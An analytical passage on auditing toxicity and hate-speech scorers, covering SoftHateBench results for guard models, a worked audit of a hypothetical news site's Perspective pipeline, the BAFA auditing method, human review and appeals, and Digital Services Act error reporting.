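Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested newer models on an even less obvious kind of implicit hate, in which the writer argues for excluding a group by appealing to values such as safety or tradition.

The researchers collected about 266,000 posts from existing hate speech datasets, filtered them down to 16,426, and used a language model to extract each post's target and hostile conclusion. They then worked backwards to an argument that would lead a reader to that conclusion without stating it. After ranking the arguments and having people check them, they kept 4,745. For example, an argument might say that groups which increase crime harm a community, and that a certain group has increased crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should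 go. A second version replaces the group's name with a coded phrase, and a third rewrites the argument as a social media post with disclaimers and hints.

| System | Original posts | Argument | Coded group name | Disguised post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa, an older classifier | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
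| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

The figures are the share of texts that each system recognised as hateful. GPT-5-mini caught far more of the arguments than HateRoBERTa, and probably more than Perspective would have, though Su and colleagues didn't test Perspective. The small version of Llama Guard did barely better than the older HateRoBERTa on the arguments and worse on the disguised posts.

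The main test contains no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether GPT-5-mini was responding to the arguments or flagging any text that criticised a group. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, detected hate more often when a coded phrase replaced the group's name than when the original post was openly hateful, which suggests that it was reacting to something other than the hostility.

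The labels also limit the scores. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 cases, and a majority saw implicit hate in 85% of the arguments, 76% of those with coded names and only 64% of the disguised posts. A model that agreed with the majority on every disguised post would therefore score about 64%, compared with GPT-5-mini's 49.8%.

Su and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on the disguised posts after adding the unstated claim about the group. The share it recognised as hateful rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They take this to mean that the model can recognise hate but fails to work out what the text implies. They may be right, but the added claim can be openly hostile, so adding it may just have made the posts easier to judge.

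Su and colleagues wrote these texts to comply with typical content policies. Many sites would want to publish a polite argument for lower immigration even if hostility motivates some of the people making it. A site can at least say where it draws that line in a policy prompt, which it can't do with Detoxify or Perspective.

### A policy prompt on ordinary tweets

Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their representative day of Twitter. They gave it a policy prompt that defined hate speech, listed five common forms, and excluded posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. The model had to answer 1 for hate and 0 for anything else.

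GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful posts, but most of the posts it flagged were not hateful. The instruction about offensive posts evidently wasn't enough to prevent these errors. Some of the disagreement may arise because the prompt's definition of hate includes "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the human annotators followed Twitter's policy. The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately.

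Only about 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, which makes the task very demanding. A model that caught 90% of the hateful tweets could wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of the others, or roughly one in 380, if half its flags were to be right. A better policy prompt could bring a model closer to that rate, but the tests so far give little reason to expect that wording alone will be enough.

GPT-5.1's answers were also less useful to moderators than a score because they were only ones and zeros. Moderators can start with the tweets that Perspective scores highest, but ones and zeros don't rank the flagged tweets. An operator could instead ask the model for a rating, or use the probability of its answer as ShieldGemma does, but would then have to choose a threshold again and check what the numbers mean for the site's own posts.

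## How to audit a pipeline that depends on an outside scorer

A site can find out how a scorer behaves on its own comments by labelling a random sample by hand and doing some simple arithmetic. Imagine a news site that gets 100,000 comments a month, about 90% in English and the rest in German. It has used Perspective for years and automatically removes every comment that scores 0.8 or higher. It now needs a replacement, and the editors want to know how the old scorer behaved before they trust a new one. All the figures for this site are invented.

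### Finding every score

The editors assume that toxicity scores enter their pipeline at one point. A search of their settings, contracts and published reports turns up five.

| Where a score enters | Source of the score | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment form | Perspective, toxicity | 0.7 | Warns the writer |
| Moderation | Perspective, toxicity | 0.8 | Removes the comment |
| Newsletter of readers' comments | Perspective, toxicity | Below 0.1 | Makes a comment eligible |
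| Chatbot that answers questions about articles | A public benchmark that uses Perspective | 0.5 | Helped the editors choose a language model |
| Report to advertisers | Perspective, toxicity | None (monthly average) | Supports a claim that discussions have become more civil |

The site chose its chatbot using a test that someone else had scored with Perspective, so it inherited the scorer's errors without sending Perspective any text itself. The report to advertisers has a different weakness, because an unannounced update to Perspective could have lowered the monthly average without any change in the comments.

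For each entry, the site records the provider, the date, the attribute, the threshold and the model version. Providers often don't give a version, so the date of the query may be the best substitute. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five services, only OpenAI and Google disclosed even the date of their model. If the scorer is a language model, the site should also keep the prompt and settings. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recommend disclosing both. The site should save the scores as well as the decisions, because a list of removals isn't enough to work out what a different threshold would have done.

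An inventory can still miss a step. Shukla and colleagues discovered Twitch's undocumented early filter only by posting messages and watching which ones appeared. The news site can do the same in a hidden comment section, where it might find a forgotten list of banned words that runs before the scorer.

### Labelling a sample

The sample used to check the scorer has to come from all comments, whatever their scores. Rereading only the removed comments would show how many removals were mistakes, but it would miss the toxic comments that the site published.

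Three people label each comment by the site's own rules. They see the conversation around it but not the score, which might sway them. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the site needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

comments. For a false positive rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n is about 456. All of these must be harmless. If 5% of comments are toxic, the site has to label about 480 to get 456 harmless ones, and it needs that many for every group and language it wants to report separately.

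About one comment in twenty names a social group, so a random sample would need about 9,600 comments to include 480 that do. Searching for such comments with a word list and sampling at random from the results takes less work. The list will miss some mentions, but the site can add terms as labellers come across them.

| Comments | Harmless ones labelled | Wrongly removed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
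| English, no group named | 456 | 14 | 3.1% ± 1.6 |
| English, group named | 456 | 55 | 12.1% ± 3.0 |
| German | 456 | 41 | 9.0% ± 2.6 |

The margins differ from 2 points because the rates differ from 5%. At a rate of 12%, a margin of 2 points would require about 1,000 harmless comments. Even with these margins, the gaps between the first row and the other two are far too large to be due to chance.

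Pooling the three samples would give a false positive rate of 8%, which is too high for the site as a whole because German comments and comments about groups make up a much larger share of the samples than of the site. Suppose a normal month has 80,000 harmless comments of the first kind, 5,000 of the second and 10,000 of the third. At rates of 3%, 12% and 9%, the site wrongly removes 2,400 + 600 + 900 = 3,900 comments, or about 4% of the harmless ones.

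Misses are harder to measure. Each sample of 480 contains only about 24 toxic comments, and if the scorer misses 20% of them, the margin of error is 16 points. A margin of 5 points would take 246 toxic comments, which means labelling nearly 5,000 comments at random. A smaller check can still reveal a severe failure, but it is too imprecise to compare languages. If the site labels 1,000 of the 92,100 comments it didn't remove and finds 11 toxic ones, it probably published about 1,000 toxic comments that month, though the true number could be from 400 to 1,600. If it also correctly removed 4,000, its false negative rate is between about 9% and 29%.

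At 20 seconds per judgment, three people can each label all 1,440 comments in eight hours, for a total of 24 hours of work. Where they split two to one, the site can calculate the error rates once with the majority label and once with the minority label. If the rates differ much, the editors may need to clarify their rules before they blame the scorer. The site can use the same labels to correct the monthly toxicity figures for advertisers, with the methods described earlier for research on online speech.

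### Choosing a threshold

The labels show what each threshold would do in a month. To choose between thresholds, the editors have to decide how bad each kind of error is. In the table, removing one harmless comment counts as one point unless moderators review flags before anything is removed.

| Threshold | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments published | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if publishing a toxic comment is three times as bad | Cost if moderators review flags |
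|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7,600 | 500 | 8,100 | 9,100 | 1,260 |
| 0.8 | 3,900 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 6,900 | 1,390 |
| 0.9 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 3,300 | 7,300 | 2,130 |

The last column uses an assumed penalty of 0.1 points for a wrong flag, to account for a moderator's time and a short delay, and 1 point for a published toxic comment. The best threshold is different in each of the three penalty columns. The editors can't get these weights from data, but writing them down at least lets colleagues dispute the weights.

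If the site has refitted the scores into real probabilities, it can skip the table. It should remove a comment when the probability of toxicity exceeds a / (a + b), where a is the harm from removing a non-toxic comment and b is the harm from publishing a toxic one. If b is three times a, the cut-off is 0.25.

The site could set a higher threshold for German comments. For comments that name a group, it might be better to have a moderator read each flagged one, since a higher threshold would also let through more attacks on those groups. Whatever the editors choose, they should test it on labelled comments they didn't use to make the choice, or it will look better than it is.

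### Preparing for updates and closures

The site can also rescore the labelled comments every month as a fixed test set. If the scorer is an ordinary classifier, even one changed score suggests an update, and the rest of the test set shows which groups the update affects. If the site had saved only decisions, it would need many more texts to detect an update. A random set of 300 texts has about a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision if the update changes 1% of decisions (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the scorer is a language model, the site needs to run it several times on each text at the start to measure how much its answers vary without an update.

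Comments change even when the model doesn't, so the site should also label a small fresh sample every few months.

A second scorer can score every comment in the background without affecting any of them. Moderators then read some of the comments on which the two scorers disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, particularly if the second scorer is Detoxify, whose training data came from Jigsaw. The main benefit is having a tested replacement if the first provider closes or raises its prices. The site also needs a rule for when a scorer returns no score. Publishing everything is risky, and holding everything would soon overwhelm the moderators, but the site could hold only comments from new accounts.

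Before 31 December, the site should run its labelled sample through Perspective and keep the scores to compare with those of any replacement. Hartmann and colleagues list Perspective's limit as one query per second. At that rate, scoring 1,440 comments takes 24 minutes, and scoring a month of comments takes about 28 hours.

### Auditing with fewer queries

For the news site, labels cost much more than queries. An outside auditor may instead have plenty of labelled data but a scorer that charges for each query or limits how many it accepts. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called BAFA, which estimates how far two groups differ in subgroup AUC, the measure of ranking within a group described earlier.

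The auditor first queries the scorer on a small, varied set of texts. BAFA then trains two small language models to imitate the scorer, matching every score received so far to within a set tolerance. Within that limit, one model is trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other to make it as small as possible. These two gaps are the ends of the range that fits the scores.

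BAFA next queries the scorer on the texts where the two imitations disagree most, because those answers should rule out the most possibilities. It retrains both imitations and repeats the process until half the width of the range is below a chosen limit, then reports the midpoint.

The team tested BAFA on about 50,000 comments from Civil Comments and about 50,000 short biographies, with 20 runs on each dataset. For the comments, they audited a classifier deliberately biased by flipping some of its training labels, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. For the biographies, they audited GPT-4.1-mini's guesses of people's occupations. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group in proportion to its size.

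| Test | Average error allowed | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, comes from the most favourable test, in which the classifier was severely biased and belonged to the same family of models as BAFA's imitations. The figure of 5,956 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652, so the saving might be closer to ninefold.

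GPT-4.1-mini is a very different kind of model from the imitations. On the biographies, BAFA did worse than simple sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, and its range contained the true gap in only about a third of the rounds, compared with at least 95% on the comments. When the range missed, it was usually by only about 0.01. An auditor of a commercial language model could use BAFA's estimate but shouldn't treat the range as a guarantee.

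The news site would gain little from BAFA. The method reduces the number of queries but not the number of labels, because each text must already be labeled for toxicity and for the group it concerns. It also needs a lot of computing power, because it retrains the imitations in every round.

Subgroup AUC can stay high even when a scorer overrates the toxicity of every comment about a group, as early tests of Perspective showed. BAFA could therefore report a small gap in this measure for a scorer that wrongly flags one group far more often than another. The team expects the approach to extend to false positive rates but didn't test this.

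### Whether human review stops the errors

Suppose the news site stops automatic removals and has moderators read all 7,900 flagged comments. They can approve the 3,900 harmless ones, but the 1,000 toxic comments that the scorer missed will still appear because they never enter the review queue.

Moderators may not catch every harmless comment that a scorer wrongly flags. On Wikipedia, software flags edits whose ORES scores cross certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold should be about equally likely to be damaging, so a jump in how often volunteers undo them must come from the flag. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) found strong evidence of this effect. The extra reversals weren't necessarily mistakes, since a flag can also draw attention to damage that volunteers would otherwise have missed.

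Suppose moderators on the news site approve 90% of the harmless comments in the queue when they can't see the scores. The site then wrongly blocks 390 of them a month. If seeing a high score beside a comment lowers the approval rate to 70%, that number triples to 1,170.

Machine advice can also reduce people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and businesses on a Chinese review platform. Those without advice showed five kinds of bias in favour of the more powerful side. Others saw suggestions that were labelled as coming from AI, but that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgments. The suggestions weakened most of the biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. Because the suggestions were of high quality, we can learn little from the experiment about how people react to a scorer that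 is often wrong about one group. Judging a customer dispute is also rather different from judging whether a comment is toxic.

The site can test whether the score sways its moderators by mixing some unflagged comments into the queue and hiding the score on a random half of all the comments there. If moderators approve fewer harmless comments when they can see the score, it is swaying them. The unflagged comments also let the site keep estimating how many harmful comments the scorer misses. In *BiasX* (2023), a similar experiment on explanations, crowdworkers judged 30 posts with no explanation, with only the targeted group named, or with a fuller account of the implied stereotype. The site could use that design to find out whether its moderators need more than a score.

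### What appeals can show

Some errors come to light only when people complain. Online platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). Users had contested 165 million (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), so about 30% of complaints succeeded. These totals cover every kind of decision about content and accounts, not only those based on toxicity scores. People presumably complain more when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all removals could be much lower than 30%.

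Appeals can still show the minimum number of wrong removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that each successful appeal is a removal the platform itself admits was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as reversals, however few people appeal. If a platform promises an error rate of at most 3% but reverses 47,000 of a million removals, it has broken its promise, unless more than 36% of those reversals were goodwill gestures or followed from new evidence. The three researchers work at Meta, and the paper is purely theoretical, though the argument is simple enough to check by hand.

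Successful appeals give only a minimum for the number of wrong removals, and the true number can be much higher. If commenters on the news site appeal 300 removals in a month and win 240, at least 3% of the 7,900 removals were wrong, but the estimate from the random sample is 49%. Few people appeal the removal of a comment, and the moderators who review appeals may make the same mistakes as the scorer. A drop in successful appeals isn't a sign of improvement, because the site could produce one by rejecting more appeals.

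Confirmed user reports similarly give a minimum number of toxic comments that the scorer missed. Relying on both minimums protects people unequally, because a group whose members seldom appeal or report will seem to suffer fewer errors than it does.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) makes parts of this audit a legal requirement. Companies that automate moderation must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these down by official EU language. Since July 2025, a standard template has included fields for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violating content caught), and for the method used to calculate them.

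When a platform restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons that mentions any use of automation. It also sends a copy to a public database. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, terms and conditions must describe both algorithmic decisions and human review. Users can then complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by automation alone. This rule protects only people who complain, since the first removal can still be fully automatic.

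Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. According to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The cases are few and unusual, and the rulings don't bind the platforms, as Courthouse News reports of one such body.

The imagined news site may be exempt from some of this. The complaint system is a duty of online platforms, and the law's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that needn't make its owner an online platform.

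Agarwal and colleagues identify two gaps in the law. It doesn't define accuracy, so a company could report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned on appeal, and then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. It also sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require companies to commit to one in advance, so a platform can report a terrible error rate and still meet its duty to report.

### What platforms have reported

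Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use the standard template, which cover the second half of 2025. Most of the figures look excellent. One way to test them is to work out how much of the content must have broken the rules for a platform's three figures to be consistent. With accuracy A, precision P and recall r, that share is

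π = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
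| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of content. TikTok's figures are possible only if nearly everything in the set broke the rules, so the set can't be a random sample of what people post. Perhaps some platforms tested their systems mainly on content they had already flagged, which would hide most misses, or averaged each measure separately over several systems. Either way, a reader can't compare TikTok's recall with Facebook's.

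YouTube's figures for user content are consistent, but they imply that its automated system catches about one violating item in 670. Its accuracy is still 98.9%, because a system that flags almost nothing is nearly always right when violations are rare. The company may have defined recall unusually.

Only Facebook and Instagram broke their figures down by all 24 official languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. The law doesn't require error rates by the group a post mentions, so a platform with the news site's error rates of 12% and 3% could report a single figure and comply.

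The reports also conflict with the public database. LinkedIn reported about 4 million removals and other restrictions made on its own initiative under its terms, but the database holds only 150,000 statements of reasons for them. For user content on YouTube, the figures are 30 million and 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) described the same contradiction in earlier reports, along with a general lack of clear methods. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, found from 439 million database entries that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, but such findings depend on labels that some platforms apply inconsistently.

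Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch doesn't show which source is right. The standard template has made mismatches easier to find, and the requirement to describe methods should also help. But so far, an operator choosing a scorer would learn more from a few hundred labelled comments than from these reports.

### Ten requirements for a successor

An audit can show a site what is wrong with an outside scorer, but the site can't fix the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern a replacement for Perspective, and they set out five technical and five governance requirements for it. The last column of the table contains suggestions for what the news site could do until a replacement exists.

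| Requirement | What it asks for | What the site can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result | Choose a scorer with fixed versions |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Test it against the site's own rules |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation | Show moderators the whole thread |
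| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Keep every labeller's vote |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language | Report German errors separately |
| Independence | An open-source tool, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates | Run an open model on its own servers |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling instructions open to outside audit | Prefer scorers that publish them |
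| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity agreed with affected communities, with disagreements preserved | Consult the groups it wrongly flags most |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes | Publish its own audit |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder | Keep a tested second scorer |

They argue that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. That seems too strict for a single site. An operator can download an open guard model, keep that version, and save a dated copy of each version of its policy prompt. But it can't easily give other researchers a common measure, because each site's prompt defines something different.

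Their case for continuous audits is also rather optimistic. They cite *Audit Me If You Can* as evidence that query-efficient methods have removed the technical obstacle, but that paper describes BAFA as a research prototype that independent auditors can't yet readily use.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that context and transparency both require more personal data about writers, targets and labellers, some of whom belong to the groups most at risk if it leaks. A scorer with data showing that a commenter is gay might recognise a reclaimed slur, but someone has to store that data. The team's own archive of Perspective scores avoids the problem by leaving out the texts, but a working scorer has to process them.

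The other obstacle is money. Research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance, and a toxicity scorer needs new tests whenever language changes. As a start, they call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group could also take over tools that companies retire. They haven't tested any system against the ten requirements or estimated what one would cost. They also acknowledge that the requirements mainly reflect researchers' priorities and may leave out those of moderators and of the communities that scorers most often misjudge.
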